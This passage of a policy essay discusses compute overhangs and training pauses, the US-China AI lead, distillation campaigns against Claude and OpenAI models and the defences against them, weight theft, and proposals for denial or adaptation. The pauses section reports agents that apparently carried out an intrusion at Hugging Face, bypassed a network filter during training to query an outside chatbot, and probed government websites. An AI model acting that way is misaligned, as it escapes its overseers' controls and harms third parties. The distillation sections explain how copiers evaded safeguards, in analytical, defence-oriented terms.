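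Moonshot's private estimate also supports it, since a company that expects to take twice as long without overseas chips would probably have moved faster with more of them. The critics' strongest evidence would be a Chinese advance that nobody with plentiful chips would have attempted and that outweighed the lost computing power. DeepSeek's traffic management meets the first condition but hardly the second, because it compensated for a handicap that unrestricted rivals didn't have.

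The gap also narrowed while the controls had large holes in them. If a quarter or more of China's computing power came from rented chips, the period up to November 2026 is weak evidence of what tight controls would do. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions later. If he is right, the controls will delay China now but reduce their own effect later.

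### The compute-overhang argument against pausing

Idle chips can also affect how fast capability grows. A compute overhang is a stock of computing power large enough to allow a sudden jump in capability once somebody uses it. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which Beijing could release with a single decision, resemble one. If someone could connect and power them all in one place, then at 400 trillion operations a second each, they could repeat the largest known Chinese training run in about a day.

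People usually raise the overhang as an objection to pausing AI development. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably make the transition slower, because there would be less of an overhang. An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning:

1. The largest training run today uses 1 unit of computing power, and the amount available triples every year. Without a pause, developers train models with 3 units after one year and 9 after two.
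2. A law forbids runs larger than 1 unit for two years. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better methods.
3. When the law expires, a developer can go straight from 1 unit to 9.
4. Nobody has ever studied a model trained with 3 units. If it would have shown a dangerous ability in a mild form, that warning never came, and the public meets the full ability all at once.

The jump is steeper than steady growth, but the 9-unit model still arrives after two years, as it would have without the law. A pause gives people more time at a level they already know, but they miss the experience they would have had with the 3-unit model. This is worthwhile if researchers have a backlog of problems they can solve on existing models, or if software maintainers need the time for repairs, but not if most safety research depends on having the newest model.

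The stock of chips may also grow more slowly during a pause, because companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy chips. If the available computing power grew by half each year instead of tripling, it would reach only 2.25 units after two years. The size of the drop in purchases would depend on demand for running existing models, which would continue. Altman's plans were in tension with his argument. A year after he made it, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would make any later overhang larger.

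A government could also lift the limit gradually. If it tripled the permitted size every six months after the pause, developers would work with 3 units for half a year before reaching 9, and would catch up with the available chips only after two more years. This works only if the government keeps its authority throughout. The overhang is most worrying when a pause collapses, for instance because a rival breaks it or a new government abandons it, and every developer rushes to use all its chips at once.

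### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, history should contain cases in which people stopped building something, its components kept improving, and the first new version far exceeded the old trend. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such cases in 2023 and found no clear example. Skyscrapers were one candidate that failed. The Empire State Building was the world's tallest building from 1931 until 1970. Steel, cranes and lifts improved during that time, but the World Trade Center tower that overtook it was only about 9 per cent taller.

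Perhaps AI developers differ from builders, who need customers for each extra floor, because developers can use a larger cluster almost as soon as they have it. The history of AI offers a partial example. Graphics processors made for video games had been improving for years when researchers used two of them in 2012 to train AlexNet, an image classifier that beat its competitors by a wide margin. OpenAI later calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every three to four months between 2012 and 2018, much faster than chips improved. Developers were drawing on chips and money that had already been available, but it took them six years, partly because they had to learn how to use many chips together. Today's developers would already have that skill after a short pause.

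### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 two leading companies withheld some computing power from their own models. OpenAI had discovered in July that its own agents had probably carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

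OpenAI went further in late September, saying it would pause any training, testing or use of its most capable models that involved tools, broadly defined. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

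These pauses, like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, were not attempts to keep a capability from others. They were also too short to test the overhang argument. If available computing power triples every year, it grows by about 4 per cent in two weeks and 10 per cent in a month. The chips may not have been idle either, since a company can use them to serve customers or train other models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many chips were unused.

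A long pause in reinforcement learning would matter much more now than it would have two years earlier. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that training after the first stage would grow from about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026, while the first stage would shrink from 67 to 7 per cent. A law that limited only the size of the first stage would therefore miss most of the training these companies do.

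### How large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise pull ahead. He wanted to keep the lead as large as possible to make room for slowing down. People in Washington told Qian that tighter chip controls would serve this purpose, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough.

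How long a leader can slow down before its rival catches up depends on the size of the lead and how much the leader slows. If the lead is L months and the leader continues at a fraction s of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a six-month lead, the leader could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for twelve. With a nine-month lead, it could work at half speed for eighteen. The formula assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. If Chinese developers rely on American models for distillation, a slower leader would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

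Qian doubts that a larger number would settle the matter. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up. She attributes this claim to supposed advantages that mostly do not affect the most capable models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

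Qian's warning is reasonable as long as nobody states in advance how large a lead would justify slowing down. If officials had promised to slow development once the lead passed nine months, critics could at least hold them to it. Officials would still have to agree on how to measure the lead, and evaluators of GLM-5.3 disagreed by two or three months about that one model. Some of the fear Qian describes is also about what China might do later, such as acquiring more chips during a slowdown. A government that waited for proof of this would already have lost part of its lead.

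The leader's unused chips would offer some protection. A country with about five times its rival's computing power could pause its largest training runs and resume them when the rival came close. But this reserve would have the same drawback as an enrichment plant that a government has chosen not to use for weapons, because rivals could not be sure it would stay unused. A Chinese official who saw the American reserve growing might decide that China should continue its own training.

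## Distillation and theft: copying a model that is served but not released

Developers who are short of chips can get some help from distillation, which means training their own models on the responses of rivals' models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but that distillation bypasses this protection because it needs only the responses. A company that sells access to a model therefore risks having it distilled, however well it guards the weights.

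### What a copier collects and what the copy learns

In distillation, the copier sends a stronger model, the teacher, many tasks, keeps the good responses, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The term once referred more narrowly to the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, in which the student learned the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible answers. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs do not reveal enough information for this method, so copiers train on text instead.

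The most useful text for distillation is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it shows how the model reached the answer. OpenAI trained some student models on a teacher model's exact reasoning and others on summaries of it. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the first group generally did better on cybersecurity tests and kept its advantage after further reinforcement learning.

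Some abilities transfer better than others. Lambert thinks a developer gains most from distillation in areas where it has no training system of its own, and that Claude's skill at using software tools was especially worth copying in early 2026. But researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make the student worse. Distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise says the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on how much computing power it has for training.

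Distillation therefore saves a copier much of the cost of producing good examples, but the copier still needs a capable base model and chips to train it. If distillation halved the total cost of reproducing a capability, and that cost was already falling 3-fold a year, a copier with a fixed budget could afford the capability 7.6 months sooner. Lambert adds that a laboratory with money but too few chips is in effect buying its rival's computing power through distillation, which he considers far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

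### What American companies say happened

In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models to build R1. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers. Anthropic based its accusations on IP addresses, shared payment methods, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

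In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

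The other two were SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which it says ran a reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. If so, anyone who tested those models through the companies' services, instead of downloading the weights, may have overrated them.

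A count of exchanges is a crude measure of what a copier gained. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would make a negligible difference to its next model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, they would total 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens. But some of the September exchanges produced no new training examples. Most of Z.ai's, for instance, cleaned up material it had already collected.

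On 30 September, OpenAI also reported a distillation campaign against its models, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign had begun by the first week of July, and its operators had extracted protected reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

### Denials and an independent check

China's commerce ministry said in July that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, and that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper the same month that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. In talks with American officials, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

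The closest thing to an independent check is a Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers had also openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material. The documents confirm that Chinese developers use American models to train their own, but not the fraudulent accounts or Anthropic's counts, which rest on the company's own records.

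It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one cause among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, because it supports chip controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. Lambert doubted in February that distillation was a crucial factor, but he wrote this before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns.

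Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American developers could face a similar complaint about the pirated books and web articles in their own training data. If Anthropic is right that distillers used fake identities and stolen payment cards, that conduct is easier to condemn than training on a model's outputs.

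### Copying the models next to the withheld one

Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Z.ai tried to distil cyber skills from Fable 5, the public model of the same class, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

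Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept the model itself out of reach but did much less to keep its abilities scarce, since GLM-5.3 still came close to it at writing browser exploits. GLM-5.3's own practice on cyber tasks helped, so nobody outside Z.ai can say how much of this ability came from distillation. But Anthropic's research suggests that general reasoning copied from a leading model can make a student model better at dangerous tasks, even when the copied text hardly mentions them. If this is right, a developer that withholds its most dangerous model and sells a slightly weaker one still gives copiers part of what they need.

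### Hidden reasoning, account checks and detection

On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data that copiers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders. It also asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original.

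*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, reports internal tests of attempts to extract its models' reasoning. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against the original GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. If attempts are independent, an attacker would now need about 500 for each success against earlier reasoning, up from about two. OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

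Both companies assessed their own defences, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how long its measures will keep working. A large percentage cut can also leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 to 99 per cent, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, and the upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in February. Copiers can also buy records of conversations that honest customers had with the model, and a provider may not be able to distinguish those conversations from any others.

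### Signs that copying has become harder

Chinese accounts suggest that the defences have had some effect. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the news site 36Kr that getting useful data might now take ten attempts instead of one. Someone else in the industry thought the defences might hurt Chinese developers more than the chip controls do. Both remarks are cited second-hand from unwire.hk because the original article has been deleted.

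Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026) cites one source who blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on the new safeguards. It also reports that Moonshot found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models increasingly difficult to distil and started using models from Google and Meta. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is also reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning.

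All these accounts come from unnamed people, and chip shortages were slowing the same companies at the same time. Still, Moonshot's move resembles Z.ai's retreat from Fable 5 in that both companies looked for a less protected teacher. One company's defences may therefore achieve little unless its closest competitors have similar ones. Switching may still set a copier back if the new teacher is weaker at the skill it wants.

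### What honest customers lose

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When a model works alone on a long task, the first sign that it has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, and a summary may leave that sign out. Hiding the reasoning also deprives academic researchers of material. Lambert recalls that prominent early work on reasoning used the traces that Google's Gemini displayed before Google hid them.

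The new rules also break some ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if a customer has changed the part of a conversation that came before Claude's reasoning. Many legitimate programs make such changes, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers can rewrite the program or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. The rule at first covered only accounts opened since 31 August, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers all accounts.

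Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false-positive rate as less than 0.1 per cent. If that applies to each request, a business that sends 5,000 requests a day could have up to five wrongly blocked daily. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer. This makes repeated probing expensive, but honest customers can also be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

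Anthropic has also withheld some capabilities from all its customers. While training Fable 5.2, it limited gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing efficient code for AI chips, according to Help Net Security. Alibaba had been collecting Claude's work on this kind of code. A university group that wanted help with such code now gets roughly what Opus 5.5 could already offer.

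### Leaked and stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, and none of the defences against distillation would prevent it. The best-known leak required little skill. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them.

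LLaMA also showed how cheaply someone could improve a model once they had its weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than the original. The project cost a tiny fraction of what it took to develop either model, because Meta had already paid for the expensive first stage and OpenAI's model had supplied the examples. Meta openly released LLaMA's successor that July, so the leak put outsiders only a few months ahead of Meta's own release policy.

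In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

Meta's arrangement for LLaMA did not stop even an ordinary recipient from sharing the file. RAND thought reaching security level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. A developer at level 3 might keep its model from criminals and still lose it to a foreign intelligence service. That would be a serious failure if the developer was withholding the model from states, but less serious if it was mainly worried about criminals and the service did not share the stolen copy.

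Governments can also threaten thieves with punishment. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed using national security law against people who steal or leak the country's AI technology. The threat might deter an employee in Beijing, but it would be less likely to deter a foreign spy and could not recover a file already on the internet.

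### Whether an announcement attracts thieves

Thieves can learn from a prominent announcement that a model exists and roughly what it is worth. Copiers also watch launches: when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But anyone could buy access to that model. Anthropic said it saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, a restricted model, which suggests that fame alone didn't make it an easy target for copying. The statement doesn't cover theft of the weights, or rule out an outsider who quietly used an approved organisation's account.

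Security against theft is most valuable for capabilities that rivals would be slow to reproduce on their own. Commey's formula for the average wait gives a rough illustration, using invented rates. Suppose a state would take an average of 12 months to match a withheld model by its own efforts, and might also steal it, at a rate of 0.2 a year. Its average wait is ten months. If publicity doubles the rate of theft to 0.4, the wait falls to 8.6 months. For a state that would otherwise need an average of five years, the same change cuts the wait from 30 months to 20.

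Keeping quiet about a model would not hide it from employees, suppliers or intelligence services that already watch the company. It would also have made Project Glasswing impossible to run on the same scale, since about 200 organisations had to know about Mythos Preview to use it. Each organisation gave attackers another account or network to try, although breaking into one would normally let them use the model but not obtain its weights. A developer could reduce the danger by announcing the model only after securing the weights against the states most likely to want it, and by checking approved users' accounts as closely as it checks the organisations.

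## Proposals: lasting denial, bought time or resilience

Even if nobody copies or steals a withheld model, another developer may publish one that comes close to it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Some want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists permanently. Others expect any delay to be temporary, and want to use it to prepare or to focus on limiting the harm once a capability has spread.

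### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for lasting denial. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, despite its limited expertise. An AI system that could guide a similar group through making and spreading a pathogen might help it kill far more people.

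They propose a test for any technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it helps attackers more and the harm could become catastrophic, governments should limit its spread. They think AI helps attackers more in biology, because a pathogen multiplies while researchers are still looking for a cure. They think the same is true for power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, is easier to defend.

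Under the plan, governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named each buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could estimate their location by timing signals, and could shut down unless the supplier regularly renewed their authorisation. Developers would guard their weights against terrorists and against employees who might leak them on principle. Governments would agree to ban the open release of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

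The plan relies on threats of sabotage rather than on denying advanced AI to China or other major powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that securing weights against such states could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. A state that sought dominance through AI would instead have to expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first through spying and covert tampering, then through open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical strikes on data centres. The three still expect rival powers to cooperate against terrorists, much as the United States helped Russia to secure nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse.

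Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them. She rejects permanent denial because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling. She imagines, by analogy, nuclear weapons that need less uranium and less enrichment every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls would therefore become both more intrusive and less effective, much as in Sytsma's economic model.

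*Superintelligence Strategy* defends chip controls by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and their performance on standard tests. This shows that more computing power makes better models, but not that a given ability will always need as much of it, which permanent denial would require.

A better argument for denial is that a terrorist group would probably download a model instead of training one, so a ban on publishing virologist-level models could still work after chip controls had failed. But every developer able to build such a model would have to obey the ban. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reported in April 2025 that some systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology tests. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by months, so governments had little time to agree on a ban.

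### Using the delay to prepare

Toner would treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. People can use that time to prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests training critical infrastructure operators, building new defensive tools and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of work required. Project Glasswing used such a buffer for software.

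Developers can give society more time to prepare by delaying a capability's wide availability. Toner supports the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can also add time by predicting a capability earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices. OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun.

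Suppose hospitals need 18 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and an open model matches the first dangerous closed one after five months. If researchers predict the ability six months before it appears, hospitals have 11 months and are still seven short. Predicting it a month earlier would help them as much as releasing the open model a month later, and would not take anything away from legitimate users. But the forecast would help only if hospitals acted on a threat that nobody had yet demonstrated.

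Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. She claims only that using buffers well will achieve more than concentrating on restricting access. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because society has much less experience with machines that might escape human control.

Part of this dispute is about what "nonproliferation" means. When Toner questions people who call for it, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to her own position. She thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do mean indefinite denial.

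### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues describe what such preparation could involve. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm a given capability does. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

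Their framework divides the path to harm into five stages. The table shows these stages for their example of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages written for particular people.

| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes persuasive messages | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Staged release, or access only through a monitored service |
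| Use | A criminal automates messages to an arms manufacturer's staff | Keeping staff contact details private; a credible threat of punishment |
| Initial harm | The messages fool someone and the criminal reaches secret files | Staff training, warnings about suspicious emails, a second employee's approval |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | False documents among the real ones; fewer incentives for experts to work for that state |

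Withholding works only at the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the other three stages avoidance, defence and remedy. These measures can reinforce one another. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs $5 million, for an annual loss of $100 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success reduces the loss to $12.5 million. Criminals would then have to increase their attempts eightfold, from 500 to 4,000, to cause the original loss. An AI system might let them do that, or might make each attempt more convincing.

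Adaptation requires society to assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them and that some damage may be irreversible. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, whereas AI models improve every few months. Because of these limits, Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and recommend staged release to give people more time to adapt.

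### Resilience without extraordinary powers

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) goes further and rejects nonproliferation as a general strategy, arguing that too many organisations already know how to build capable models. An estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues supports this claim: by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

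They also think that relying on a few guarded models makes society fragile, because a single leak can remove the main protection. If thousands of products use the same model, a flaw in it affects all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the few companies that hold the models would have the access that serious safety research requires.

Refusals cannot fill the gap, in their view, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or from a criminal who will combine it with stolen contact details. Email filters and secure browsers can stop a phishing attack whichever model wrote the message.

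Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, after the writer Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They identify three marks of such action: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June order on Fable 5 arguably had all three, since Commerce acted by private letter, against a developer and its customers, to prevent misuse by others. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls, however, as a modest intervention, and think voluntary pre-release tests could give defenders useful time.

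Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that defenders fared much worse in the early days of the internet, when teenagers brought down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the AI transition too, and consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

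Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government has been poor at providing. An official, by contrast, can restrict a company with one letter. They reply that denial without resilience leaves society more exposed when the denial fails. This is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it doesn't show that governments will. If they don't, even a few months of denial may be worth having.

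The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects their comparison of AI with earlier technologies but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right anyway, because slowing defenders while adversaries speed up would be especially dangerous.

### Opening models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer may open a model only as far as it can show that doing so is safe. Most current models could remain available to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares volunteers' health data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox without handling the weights. If no arrangement was safe enough, the developer would not release the model at all.

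Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with help from specialists, who may disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on biological risk. The US National Academies studied specialised design tools and found that they could not independently produce a pandemic pathogen. RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. The reports are compatible, but a regulator who had read only one might set a very different threshold from a regulator who had read only the other.

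The system also fails if one developer publishes what another withholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. That score does not show that R1 was equally dangerous in biology, but no common standard required DeepSeek to find out. Vetted access can fail too, as the LLaMA leak showed.

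Özcan and colleagues want institutes in different countries to agree on common tests, and hope that better safeguards will eventually make it safe to release more capable models openly. They write that techniques for making models resist tampering, or for erasing dangerous knowledge from them, are still at an early stage. China's proposed export licences could in principle enforce tiers on the developers that publish most of the strongest open models, but the draft would let many open releases through automatically.

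### How long a delay lasts and whether defence catches up

Everyone in this debate accepts that withholding can delay some people, but they disagree widely about how long. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, while Toner speaks of months or years. Both estimates can be right because the delay depends on the attacker. A gang that can rent large machines could run GLM-5.3 within months of Mythos Preview's launch. Someone who wants a similar capability on a home computer may have to wait a couple of years.

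Defenders also need different amounts of time. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the update within days, while volunteer maintainers may take months. A hospital with backup power and copies of its data can often recover from a cyberattack. But nobody can recall a contagious pathogen, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that biological attackers still need laboratory skills and materials, as anyone misusing Evo 2 would, and that checks on these work whether or not the attackers used AI. Protective equipment also works before anyone has identified the pathogen. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the practical difficulty will remain as AI gets better at guiding laboratory work. If most of it remains, the world can prepare for biological attacks much as it does for cyberattacks, but if AI removes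 it, a single successful attack could cause a pandemic despite good defences.

This uncertainty justifies longer restrictions on a narrow set of biological abilities and data than on tools for finding software flaws. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for this distinction, since it favours wide release wherever defenders gain more than attackers.

### Concentrated power and those who would build anyway

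In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a conflict that compromise cannot resolve. Preventing an uncontrollable superintelligence may require a few institutions to control AI, but protecting people from governments and companies that abuse AI requires spreading that control more widely. Measures such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection help in either case. Open models promote competition and give more defenders access, but they would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open models for now and be ready to change course.

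Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also oppose a monopoly, and warn that an American attempt to build superintelligence first would provoke sabotage. But if chips needed regular authorisation to keep working, whoever granted it could switch off a critic's data centre as easily as a terrorist's. Toner doubts that such features would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Limiting them to the giant clusters covered by such an agreement would make this power much narrower. Published criteria and an expiry date, both of which the June order on Fable 5 lacked, would limit it further.

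People who most fear a pandemic will still accept more central control than people who most fear abuse by governments. They may also disagree about whether that control would achieve anything. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that motivated adversaries will train their own tools, so restrictions mainly keep them from defenders. This is plausible for states and large companies, as the rival versions of AlphaFold 3 suggest, but much less so for a small terrorist group, which could not train a leading model.

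Such a group can still get the capability without any effort of its own if a restriction leads a foreign company to build a substitute and publish the weights. A policy aimed only at terrorists therefore needs the cooperation of every developer able to publish a dangerous model, including any that started building because someone refused to sell them one.
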